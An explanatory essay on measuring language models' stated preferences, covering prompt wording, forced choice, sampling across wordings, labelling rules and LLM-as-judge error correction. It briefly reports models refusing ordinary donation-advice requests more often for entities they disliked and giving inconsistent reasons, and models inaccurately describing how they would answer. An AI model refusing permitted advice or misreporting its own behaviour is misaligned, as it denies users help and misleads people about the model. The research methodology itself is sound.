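Naming the kind of appointment is the closest comparison here to adding an example to the selling question. For Mixtral, a model from Mistral, the price was €7.95 with no kind named, €31.98 for a family doctor and €2.10 for a lawyer, while Llama's price didn't change. Mentioning an e-book as an example could likewise make e-books a more common answer, or a less common one if the model treats the example as already used, but these results don't show which.

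For most of the models, the price depended on whether the prompt mentioned the user's gender, rather than which gender it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price was €11.09 for "a user", €8.87 for "a female user" and €8.57 for "a male user". Without the male variant as a control, a researcher would have reported a 20% discount on women's time.

### Order, letters and the octopus

Buchanan and Foster found that an option's position can sway a choice between portfolios. In the country experiment, about a fifth of the choices changed when the two countries swapped places, and Trhlik and colleagues left those out of their main test. They cite two studies with less sensitive setups. In an audit of GPT-4o mini by Kerche and colleagues, 97% of choices stayed the same after the swap. In a study by Mazeika and colleagues, the fitted preferences changed little under new option labels and translation into seven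 languages.

Rating scales raise the same problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the scale, so that it went up from "not at all important" instead of down to it, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions. It makes little sense to describe a model's answers as closer to one country's than another's when reversing the scale moves them that far.

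The order of two questions can also matter. For *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favorite animal, ten times each in new chats. They named the octopus 37 times out of 40. In 12 more new chats, three per model, he first asked for their second-favorite animal, and they named the octopus 11 times. When he then asked for the favorite in those same chats, eight named a crow, a raven or the corvid family.

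Twelve chats is a small sample, but even the lower end of the Wilson interval for 11 of 12 is about 65%, far too high for an animal that the same models put first when asked directly. The word "second" seems to have had almost no effect on which animal the models named. They named their first choice, then had to find another animal to put above it. A prompt for the "second-best thing to sell" might also bring out templates, and a prompt that asks for the buyer first could change which product follows, though both are guesses by analogy.

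The models also failed to predict the effect. Schwitzgebel asked the chats that had ranked the octopus second whether they would have chosen it if he had asked for the favorite first, and all said no or probably not. When asked how often they would name the octopus as their favorite, Grok and ChatGPT answered zero or close to it, while Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%.

He considers a possible solution, based on the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that the thing one talks to is the conversation itself. Each chat might then create a new speaker, and this one really does like crows best. But an accurate speaker of that kind should have replied that it wouldn't have existed if the first question had been different, and that another speaker would have picked the octopus. On either reading, researchers can learn the share under another wording only by sampling that wording.

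The 37 of 40 result may depend on details of the setup. Sean Harrington's *AI loves octopuses* reports asking 22 models the same question 113 times each. The octopus got 37%, the dolphin 24% and the dog 12%. Schwitzgebel suggests that the gap may come from the choice of models, the exact prompt, model updates or traces of his own past use.

### Having to choose

A prompt that says "Name one thing" rules out the answer "I have no preference", so it can create a ranking where the model would otherwise report none. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate pairs from the same 11 countries on two scales. A hierarchy of countries appeared on the four-point scale, which had no midpoint, but when a fifth point labelled "No preference" was added in the middle, the model chose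 it for every pair.

Khan and colleagues read this as a sign that the hierarchy comes from the method, but that is only part of the explanation. Training could have taught the model that the neutral answer is the proper one about human lives, and a leaning that appears only in forced choices would still matter in a task that requires a decision. One scale measures whether the model will state a difference, and the other measures which way it leans when it has to choose. A 62% share from a prompt that demands one product shows only which way the model leans.

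The answer format also affects the answers. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which of two tasks to do, from a set of twelve that ranged from writing a poem to designing a deadly virus. They answered either in free text, where they could decline, or in a structured format that accepted only one of the two options. Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, so the models favored and avoided the same tasks. The strength of the ratings differed, for some tasks by more than the margin of error. One reason is that the models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks when they could. The experimenter used five phrasings of each question to make the ratings less dependent on any single phrasing, but pooled the results, so the ratings don't show how much the answers varied with the phrasing.

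Rewording a question to avoid refusals can hide a problem without solving it. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) reworded a survey question about the importance of God because AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, sometimes refused to answer the original. The new wording made this the least reliable of their ten questions. When they restored the original, it became the sixth least reliable, and the refusals reappeared.

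### Tone and role in the system prompt

In their main experiment, Nguyen and Ahmad varied only the system prompt. They told 12 models "You are a human being" in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, with ten phrasings of each, such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". The ten answers placed each model on a map of cultural values based on surveys in 88 countries. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on this map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11.

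For each model and question, the paper also compares noise with signal. Noise is the standard deviation across ten random seeds plus the standard deviation across the 30 wordings, and signal is the standard deviation between models. Noise was larger than signal in 49 of 117 cases (42%). That figure is somewhat high, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller than their simple sum. If each source of noise were 0.6 times the signal, adding them would give 1.2 times the signal, but combining them correctly would give 0.85.

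The apparent effect of wording also depends on whether one counts the changed answers or measures the size of the changes. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original rating in 25 of 29 rewordings. But the standard deviation of its ratings was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of these changes can't have been large. A change from one product to another, such as from "tutoring" to "templates", can't be measured as small or large in this way.

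A role can affect answers much as tone does. When Khan and colleagues had models rate cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, the ratings differed by more than chance on three of the six cultural traits tested. They chose roles they thought shouldn't disagree about what makes a good letter, though an applicant and a manager reasonably might. Changing "you" to "a person" in the selling question is a bigger step. With "you", the model can answer either as a program, which might sell its own writing, or as an imaginary human with a laptop and free evenings. "A person" leaves only the human reading, as would a system prompt that says "You are a human being".

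### Dividing the samples among wordings

Suppose there are many wordings that mean the same thing, and wording k has a true share p_k. These shares have mean μ and standard deviation τ, the between-wording spread. A researcher draws K wordings at random, takes n samples of each, and averages the K observed shares.

That average has two sources of error. The chosen wordings may not be typical, which contributes a variance of τ²/K. The samples are also random draws, which contributes W/(Kn), where W is the average of p_k(1 − p_k), the variance of a single reply within a wording. So

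Var = τ²/K + W/(Kn), where W = μ(1 − μ) − τ².

This is the law of total variance, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses to separate differences between test questions from random differences between replies to one question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for test items, temperatures and judge models. In both versions, extra samples reduce only the error from random differences between replies to the same question.

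If the average share is 62% and the between-wording spread is 15 points (an invented figure), then τ² is 0.0225 and W is 0.2356 − 0.0225, or 0.2131. The table gives the standard error for several ways of allocating the requests.

| Wordings | Samples of each | Total requests | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.6 |
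| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15.0 |

Ten samples of each of ten wordings give a much smaller error than 10,000 samples of one wording. In the second-to-last case, where every sample has its own randomly chosen wording, the error is 4.9 points, the same as the simple formula gave for 62 of 100 replies. The formula therefore gives the right error for the selling question in general when samples are drawn this way, but for 100 samples of a single wording, the error it gives is too small by a factor of three.

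With only one sample per wording, however, the effect of the wording can't be separated from random variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how far changes to the prompt affect models' scores, ran each variant once and notes that the variance it attributes to the prompt may include this random variation. That figure is therefore an upper bound on the variance due to the prompt. Separating the two sources requires at least two samples per wording, and ten make it easier.

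Even then, the raw scatter exaggerates the effect of wording. With ten samples each, the ten observed shares in the example would have a standard deviation of about 21 points, although the true spread is 15. If wording had no effect at all, they would still scatter by about 15 points through chance. To estimate the true spread, take the variance s² of the observed shares p̂_k and subtract the part due to sampling:

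τ² ≈ s² − average of p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/(n − 1).

The standard error of the overall average needs no such correction, since it is s/√K, here 21/√10, or 6.6 points. With only ten wordings, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 47% to 77%.

### How large the spread is in practice

The fifteen-point figure is an assumption, and measured effects of wording range from almost nothing to more than a third of all variance. Messing broke down the error in a safety test in which models judged other models' replies. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the error, differences in how wording affected each judge for 12.4%, and the choice of judge for 43.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% under four wordings.

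*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For the number of ideas, it attributes 4% to the prompt and 34% to sampling. The same replies can thus be much more sensitive to wording on one measure than on another. In the selling example, the share of digital products and the share of small-business buyers would each need its own estimate of τ.

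Wording seems to matter less for questions with a right answer. *p1* (2026), a study of how to improve system prompts automatically, found that different system prompts led to clearly different scores on a test of following instructions. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, random variation between replies outweighed the differences between prompts. Trhlik and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind: context changed the choices in 40% of comparisons on matters of taste and 31% on matters of fact. What to sell has no right answer, so there is little reason to expect a small spread across wordings, and a pilot with five or ten wordings requires few resources.

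### Are they still the same question?

All of this arithmetic assumes a set of wordings that mean the same thing, and one can object that no such set exists. Harrington asked models separately for their favorite animal, the best animal and the most wonderful animal. A person could give three different answers without contradiction. On this view, a model that answers two phrasings differently may be correctly recognizing a difference in meaning, and an average over both does not measure its answer to either question.

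*Alignment Revisited* found that a model's answers can change substantially when a general question is replaced by a concrete scenario. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general yes-or-no questions, paraphrased each ten times, and treated the share of answers favoring a principle as the model's stated belief. They then gave the model concrete scenarios that changed one factor at a time, such as a name, a role or a probability, and measured how far the share moved. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one of the questions about risk, the difference for GPT-4.1 was 1.00, a complete reversal.

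Part of that average must be noise, since the shares of heads in two sets of ten coin tosses differ by 0.18 on average. More importantly, some of the pairs contain two different questions. One general question is whether people put looks above financial success when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model is told "You are Peter" and chooses which of two women he likes. A model could consistently answer that most people care about looks and that Peter prefers the higher earner. The ten paraphrases reduce the effect of any one phrasing of the general question, but the scenario is still a different question.

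Messing treats wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. "What would you sell?" and "If you sold one thing, what would it be?" meet this rule. "What could a person sell?" arguably breaks it because it changes the seller, and Collier's instruction to avoid the obvious answer clearly breaks it. The changes described two sections ago that altered the results, such as asking for a price instead of a choice or turning a job seeker into a trader, also break it.

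The rule leaves some cases in dispute, so the spread should be reported with the average. If the average is 62% and the spread across wordings is 15 points, the share under another wording from the same pool would usually lie between 33% and 91%. Testing more wordings would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not narrow this range. The range is what matters to a user who will ask the question once, in her own words.

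Listing the separate shares is better still, because the spread may have a pattern. Suppose that five of the ten wordings use "you" and average 76%, while the other five use "a person" and average 48%. The overall average is 62%. If the between-wording standard deviation is 15 points, the difference between the two groups accounts for nearly 90% of the between-wording variance, and the spread within each group is only about 5 points. The objection would then be right that these are two questions, each with a fairly stable answer. If the shares show no identifiable pattern, treating the differences as error is more defensible. Trhlik and colleagues similarly propose that any claim about a model's preferences should come with the framings that produced it.

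Publishing every wording also guards against the prompt hacking that Horton and colleagues warn about. If the true shares for different wordings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest of ten will on average be 23 points above the mean, so reporting only that one would turn 62% into about 85%. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their design before they collect answers. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the system prompt in advance and reporting results for at least one alternative.

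## How do labelling choices change the result?

Someone has to decide which replies count as the same answer, even when a researcher publishes every wording. In the invented example, digital products reach 62% only because the labeller put 34 templates and 28 e-books or courses under one label. The table applies other reasonable labelling rules to the same 100 replies. Its last row assumes that 18 of the templates are spreadsheets and 16 are designs, and that the other 28 digital products are 17 e-books and 11 courses.

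| Rule | Most common product | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, out of all 100 replies | Digital products | 62% |
| Original labels, without the five non-answers | Digital products | 65% |
| Software tools count as digital products | Digital products | 71% |
| Software tools count, and non-answers don't | Digital products | 75% |
| Templates separate from e-books and courses | Templates | 34% |
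| Spreadsheets, designs, e-books and courses all separate | Freelance services | 21% |

Freelance services lead in the last row, with no more replies than before, because the labeller split digital products into four labels and kept services as one. Splitting services into editing, tutoring and so on could put spreadsheets first. The most common answer therefore depends on how broad the labels are relative to each other.

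Finer labels also make a model look less consistent. The chance that two randomly chosen replies have the same label is 44% with the original labels and 25% when templates have their own labels.

How broad a label should be depends on what the result is for. The broad label is needed to find out whether models steer people towards digital goods, but someone who already sells templates and worries about new competitors needs the narrow one.

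Collier's figure of 98% for index funds is based on a broad label. *US index trackers*, a page on a commercial site, gives results for ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, which were each asked up to 100 times to name specific funds. VTI came first in 78%, 71% and 100% of replies respectively. The prompt asked for a fund that tracks the whole US market, so nearly every reply would count as the same answer under Collier's label. Two chatbots could therefore both recommend index funds 98% of the time but recommend different companies' funds.

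Researchers who choose categories after reading the replies may also fit them to a pattern they have just noticed. In an experiment described in Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans*, 29 of 35 responses "expressed essentially the same idea", that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. But one of the article's examples, from Gemini 4 Argon, was that people use their intelligence to defend decisions they made by instinct, which is a claim about rationalization and doesn't require a group. Separate labels for conformity and rationalization would probably split the 29, though the article quotes too few responses to show how evenly.

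### Replies that name nothing, or several things

The 62% estimates the share of all users who would get a recommendation for a digital product. The 65% leaves out users who would get no recommendation. With five non-answers, the choice between them hardly matters. Even if all five had named a digital product, the share would only be 67%.

Whether the total includes declined replies matters much more when models decline at different rates. Suppose a second model names a digital product in 45 of 100 replies, names something else in 15 and gives no single answer in 40. Digital products make up 45% of all its replies but 75% of its answers. The second model therefore recommends digital products less often than the first as a share of all replies, but more often as a share of answers.

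The 98% for index funds is a share of the answers that named something. Neely doesn't report how many replies named nothing, but if a fifth had, index funds would make up 78% of all replies. He describes the 90% for computer science simply as a share of answers, so the two percentages may have different denominators.

Gautam Parab independently recounted the same published answers, so sampling error can't explain why his figures differ from Collier's. The difference must come from the counting, which includes the labels, the treatment of non-answers, any exclusions and any mistakes. The recount supports the overall pattern, but Neely's summary gives neither Parab's percentages nor the rules behind them, so readers can't tell from it how sensitive the 98% is to any particular rule.

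A percentage can safely leave out replies to a different question. *Store of Value* reports a follow-up to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's study, with 13 new models and 3,276 replies. Each of its percentages is calculated from the 819 replies about one of the four uses of money, which is the right denominator for a claim about saving or paying. The follow-up kept the original questions and classification, so new categories can't explain a difference between the two studies, but new sampling settings could, because the follow-up used each provider's defaults.

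It helps to record different kinds of non-answers separately. The leaner protocol for everyday advice separates refusals from hedges, which include replies that give several answers. For example, "Templates if you can design, tutoring if you can't" is a hedge, and a researcher could later count it for either product. Researchers can't count a refusal for any product, though it may be the best reply to some questions.

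Replies that name several products also need a labelling rule. Suppose a model is not required to give a single answer, and of 100 replies, 40 name only templates, 20 name only tutoring, and 40 name both, with tutoring first.

| Rule | Templates | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Count the first product named | 40% | 60% |
| Count every product named | 80% | 60% |
| Give each product half of a shared reply | 60% | 40% |
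| Treat shared replies as non-answers | 40% | 20% |

Counting only the first product assumes that models list their preferred product first, but a model might equally begin with the easiest suggestion. Counting every product gives higher shares to a model that writes longer lists.

*The AIs seem like EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked models "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" When a reply listed several causes without ranking them, the author treated the order of listing as the ranking. The author also merged related charities, so a reply that named two global health charities and then an animal charity counted as two causes, with global health first. The post acknowledges that this sometimes required "somewhat arbitrary judgment calls".

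### Who buys what

Buyers are harder to sort than products because some replies describe them by size ("small businesses") and others by trade ("photographers"). A self-employed wedding photographer is a freelancer, a small business and a member of a creative trade. Counting freelancers as one-person businesses raises the share for small businesses from 54% to 80%, while sorting by trade removes both the freelancer and small-business labels. A safer approach is to record size and trade separately, with "not stated" as an option for each, and decide later which to report.

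The most common product and the most common buyer may not form the most common pair, so combining them into the headline "Models would sell digital products to small businesses" can misdescribe the replies. If every reply naming freelancers (26), AI agents (8) or another buyer (7) offered a digital product, those replies would account for 41 of the 62 digital products. Only 21 replies, about a fifth of the sample, would then fit the headline, and the other 33 replies with small-business buyers would offer services, software or something else. The most common pair would be a digital product for freelancers, with 26 replies.

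A cross-tabulation, a table with products in the rows and buyers in the columns, avoids this mistake. But it spreads the 100 replies thinly, since four products and four buyers make 16 cells. A reply is also sure to land in the correct cell only if both its labels are right. If each label is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time.

### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

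A labeller can choose to use broad labels, but applying one to the wrong reply is still an error. For example, recording the buyer of "listing templates for real estate agents" as AI agents would be wrong under any sensible scheme.

Two rates describe such errors. Sensitivity is the probability that the labeller applies a label to a reply that should have it, and specificity is the probability that the labeller leaves it off a reply that shouldn't. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these rates to correct the scores that one model gives another's answers. Its method builds on a 1978 formula that works for any yes-or-no label.

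The labelled replies consist of correct detections and false alarms. If the true share is θ, then

observed = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected share:

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the invented example, 8% of replies have the label for AI agents or their operators. The labeller has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so the corrected share is 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. Out of 100 replies, about 3.2 get this label correctly and 4.8 get it wrongly. More than half of these labels are therefore wrong, although the labeller classifies about 95% of all replies correctly.

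With a specificity of 0.92, the corrected share is zero. The labeller would put 8% of replies in the AI agents category even if none mentioned AI agents, so every reply counted there could be a labelling error. With a specificity of 0.90, the corrected share is −2.5%. A share can't be negative, so either chance has affected the count or the assumed rates are wrong.

The same errors have the opposite effect on common labels, lowering their observed share. With the first pair of rates, an observed 62% for digital products rises to 67% after correction, because the labeller misses more of them than it adds by mistake. At these rates, the two kinds of error cancel when the true share is one third, so the observed share is too high below that point and too low above it.

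When two models are compared, the labeller may be less accurate on one model's replies than on the other's. Suppose both models name AI agents 5% of the time, and the labeller's sensitivity is 0.90 for each. If its specificity is 0.98 for one model's short replies and 0.92 for the other's long ones, the observed shares are 6.4% and 12.1%. The second model appears to name AI agents almost twice as often, even though the true rates are equal. A checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore requires researchers to justify applying one set of error rates to several models.

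### Where the error rates come from

To estimate the two rates, a researcher can label a random sample of replies by hand, without seeing the labeller's decisions, and then compare the two sets of labels. Using a sample saves a lot of work when there are 10,000 replies, but it adds uncertainty, so with only 100 replies she may as well label them all by hand.

Let n be the number of replies in the full run, m₁ the number of hand-labelled replies that deserve the label, and m₀ the number that don't. Write Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and p for the observed share. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the corrected share:

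Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The three terms in the numerator reflect the limited number of replies, the uncertain specificity and the uncertain sensitivity. Dividing by the squared denominator of the correction formula increases all three.

Suppose the labeller marks 8% of 10,000 replies as naming AI agents. The margin of error on this uncorrected share is about half a point. The researcher then labels 200 replies by hand and finds that seven deserve the label and 193 don't. If the labeller's estimated accuracy is 0.90 on replies that deserve the label and 0.95 on those that don't, the standard error of the corrected share is 1.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 0% to about 7%, and it is nearly all due to the small number of hand-labelled replies.

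She could also use the 200 hand labels alone. Seven of the 200 have this label, which also gives 3.5%, with a standard error of only 1.3 points, so adding the 10,000 automatic labels and the correction makes this estimate less precise. For digital products, adding them helps, reducing the standard error from 3.3 points to 2.4. Lee and colleagues likewise find that the advantage over human labels depends on the true share and the two error rates.

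Other methods can combine the two sets of labels with less variance, but Lee and colleagues show that they can become biased when the hand-labelled replies aren't representative of the rest. This could happen if a researcher hand-labelled an earlier batch in which AI agents were more common. The 1978 formula still works in that case as long as the labeller's error rates stay the same, but a new model that writes differently could change those rates too.

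The correction also treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. This assumption is reasonable for telling AI agents from real estate agents, but less so for deciding whether a recorded course with a weekly live call is a digital product or a service. A second person with the same instructions might label the course differently, and both of the labeller's error rates would then depend on who did the hand labelling.

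### Models as labellers

Most large runs use a language model as the labeller, so the results depend partly on which model is chosen. In a study by the company Lenz, five model setups sorted the same claims into four categories. The last column is the sum of the first two.

| Labeller | True | Mostly true | Misleading | False | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 16% | 12% | 30% | 58% |
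| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 26% | 19% | 17% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 3% | 3% | 40% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 52% | 4% | 9% | 35% | 56% |
| Sonar Pro | 35% | 23% | 16% | 26% | 58% |

The share of true claims ranges from 35% to 54%, although each figure has a 95% interval of only about three points either way. Merging the two favorable categories reduces the range from 19 points to 8, so much of the disagreement is about the boundary between "true" and "mostly true". Judging a claim is harder than spotting an e-book in a reply, but overlapping labels, such as "template" and "software tool", could cause similar disagreement.

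Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied how such disagreements affect research findings. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several versions of the instructions, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They then checked whether each conclusion matched the one from human labels.

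Labels from the best models, with more than 70 billion parameters, led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest models did so in about half. The rate ranged from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% in some setups for classifying political ideology or the framing of an issue. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one.

Part of this comes from the strict standard, under which a result counts as wrong even if it only moves from just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance to just outside it. The error rate approached 70% for results near that threshold. The texts also included human writing such as party manifestos, which is more varied than a model's answer to a short question about selling. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that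 authors state whether a model labels other models' output or text from elsewhere, and the 31% may not carry over from one to the other.

Baumann and colleagues also tried to get wrong results on purpose. By choosing among their models and a few paraphrased instructions, they could produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, hide 98.1% of the real effects, and reverse the direction of 68.3%. When they didn't choose on purpose, the phrasing of the instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. Both findings can be true because someone looking for a particular result needs only one setup that gives it.

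Human labels gave better protection against false findings. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of tests for a nonexistent effect came out positive, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections lowered the rate of false findings to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

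Few researchers seem to check whether their labelling choices change the result. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text for social science. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 did not address how to validate the labels.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

A researcher who fixes the categories before collecting replies can't fit the categories to the result, but she may miss answers nobody expected, which then end up under "other". In the invented example "other" holds three products, but if it held 30, the scheme would hide a large part of the result. She can reduce this problem by reading a pilot batch, drawing up the categories from it and then labelling new replies. Some labels may still be broader than others, so she still needs to report how the lead changes when she splits or merges them.

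Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a labelling model register its setup beforehand and report every combination of settings they tried. This makes a deliberate search for a result easier to detect, but researchers acting in good faith can still register a setup that labels inaccurately.

Employing two labellers shows where the instructions are unclear, but raw agreement is misleading for rare labels. Two labellers who each apply a label to a random 8% of replies agree 85% of the time, because both usually withhold it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

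κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement statistic κ is 0 when the labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In this case they agree 92% of the time, but κ is only about 0.46. A high κ doesn't prove the labels are accurate, since two models trained on similar text may both mistake real estate agents for AI agents. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well human labellers agreed on a task and how often model labels led to wrong conclusions on it.

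A stricter answer format can remove the need for a labeller. In an earlier edition of his census, Parikh asked 44 models to "pick a word -- any word", and "serendipity" made up 41% of the answers. A program can count identical words, and anyone can repeat the count. But the same method would treat "templates" and "spreadsheets" as unrelated, and a one-word reply can't also name a buyer.

Publishing the raw replies lets other people apply their own labelling rules, as Parab did with Collier's data. Crow Tech's *LLM forced-choice study* (2026) released its code and summary data but not the full log of replies, so readers can check its arithmetic but can't relabel the answers. Even with raw replies, readers can't tell what a model that hedged would have chosen if pressed to choose.

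## Is a repeated answer a preference, and does the model act on it?

Even if the 62% share for digital products holds up under many wordings and two labellers agree on the labels, there are at least four ways to interpret it. These interpretations imply different things about what the model would do if someone gave it $1,000 and told it to start a business.

| Reading of the 62% | What the model should choose when it runs the business |
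|---|---|
| Disposition: the model leans towards digital products whenever it has to choose | Digital products about as often as it names them, even when another product would earn slightly more |
| Typical answer: texts about earning extra money often name digital products | Digital products at first, then other things as market research and messages fill its context |
| Advice: digital products suit the kind of person who usually asks | Whatever suits the agent's own tools and budget, which may be something else |
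| Character: the model answers as a person with a laptop and free evenings | Whatever suits the character that the system prompt assigns |

These readings can overlap. A model's disposition may come from what is typical in its training text, much as a person's taste in food comes from what the family cooked, and a character the model plays can have dispositions too. Knowing where a disposition comes from therefore doesn't tell us whether the model acts on it.

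### The case from consistent choices

The best evidence for a disposition is consistency across very many forced choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from small gifts to changes in the legal status of AI. Each pair was sampled 20 times, ten in each order. By default, the method picks about 9,000 informative pairs from the 124,750 possible.

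They then fitted a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Because a model's answers vary, they treated the value of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that templates have a mean of 0.5, tutoring 0 and dog walking −0.5, and that every variance is 0.5. The model should choose templates over tutoring 69% of the time, tutoring over dog walking 69% of the time, and templates over dog walking 84% of the time. If it instead chose dog walking over templates in most samples, no set of values could reproduce all three results.

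Fitted values can therefore predict which option a model will favor in pairs left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, they did so correctly in 92.0% of such pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on the MMLU knowledge test (correlation 0.76). The largest models preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. In larger models, Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the fitted values from the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads an outcome.

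They conclude that models have value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. The results rule out random answers, but the typical-answer reading also predicts that answers will be coherent, and more so in larger models. People mostly write as though $5,000 is better than a coffee mug, and larger models learn such regularities more accurately. A consistent ranking doesn't require preferences, since a printed price list has one too. Distinguishing a disposition from a typical answer requires testing whether the ranking governs anything besides the model's next answer.

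What the models were ranking is also disputed. The prompts asked which of two observations about the world a model would prefer. A critic who reran some of the experiments pointed out that an observation can imply more than the event it describes. News that someone in the United States survived malaria, for example, also suggests an unusual outbreak there, whereas malaria is common in Nigeria. A model could therefore prefer news of a survivor in Nigeria and still value both lives equally. When the critic's prompt made clear that only one of the two people would be saved, the gaps between countries became much smaller.

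The paper's lead author replied that the prompts deliberately compared states of the world. The experiment also specified terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, so he thought that learning about a patient in one country implied nothing further. He added that the relative values changed little when the prompt described people "who would otherwise die". But he accepted that a model has no single utility function. When the models could reason before answering, they valued lives in different countries much more equally.

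That concession matters for selling, because an agent that runs a business usually reasons at length before it spends money. The selling question also implies details it doesn't state. "You sell a budget template" suggests a few dollars for no further work, while "you sell an hour of tutoring" suggests a larger sum and an hour spent, so a model that chooses between them may be comparing incomes.

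The critic also objected that the models had only answered hypothetical questions. The lead author pointed to a test in which the models answered in their own words, for example about which painting they would save from a burning museum, and the researchers compared those answers with the fitted values. He argued that what a language model says is in effect what it does. The critic replied that no painting was in danger and that a model can easily tell. The author's argument works well for a chat product that recommends something to sell, because the recommendation is all the model does, but less well for an agent with a bank account, which takes many further steps after naming a product.

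### Advice follows the ranking, but effort mostly does not

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether stated preferences carry over into other requests. They used 72 entities to which a user might donate. Five models chose the entity they preferred from each of the 2,556 possible pairs, five times per pair, with minimal reasoning. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by wins and losses. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

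In separate requests, the models then advised a user which of two entities to donate to. The more a model preferred an entity, the more often it recommended that entity, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to distribute, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The pairwise result is strong partly because the two tasks are so alike. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" call for the same kind of comparison. The prompt for advice also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues think may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. In addition, a rank correlation compares only the order of the options, not their shares. If a model named digital products, services and software in 62%, 21% and 9% of its answers but chose them in 40%, 35% and 20% of its actions, the correlation would still be 1.

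The models also refused more often when a pair included entities they liked less. Slama and colleagues repeated each request until they got a valid answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. The correlation between an entity's preference rank and its rank by number of attempts was 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models gave different reasons for refusing, depending on the entities. They called the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals for the least-preferred quarter of entities, and in 96% to 99% for the most-preferred quarter. Discarding refusals therefore loses some information about the options.

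The models' preferences did not consistently predict the quality of their work. In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the user would donate the prize for correct answers to a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. Longer tasks that required tools provided no evidence that preferences affected performance.

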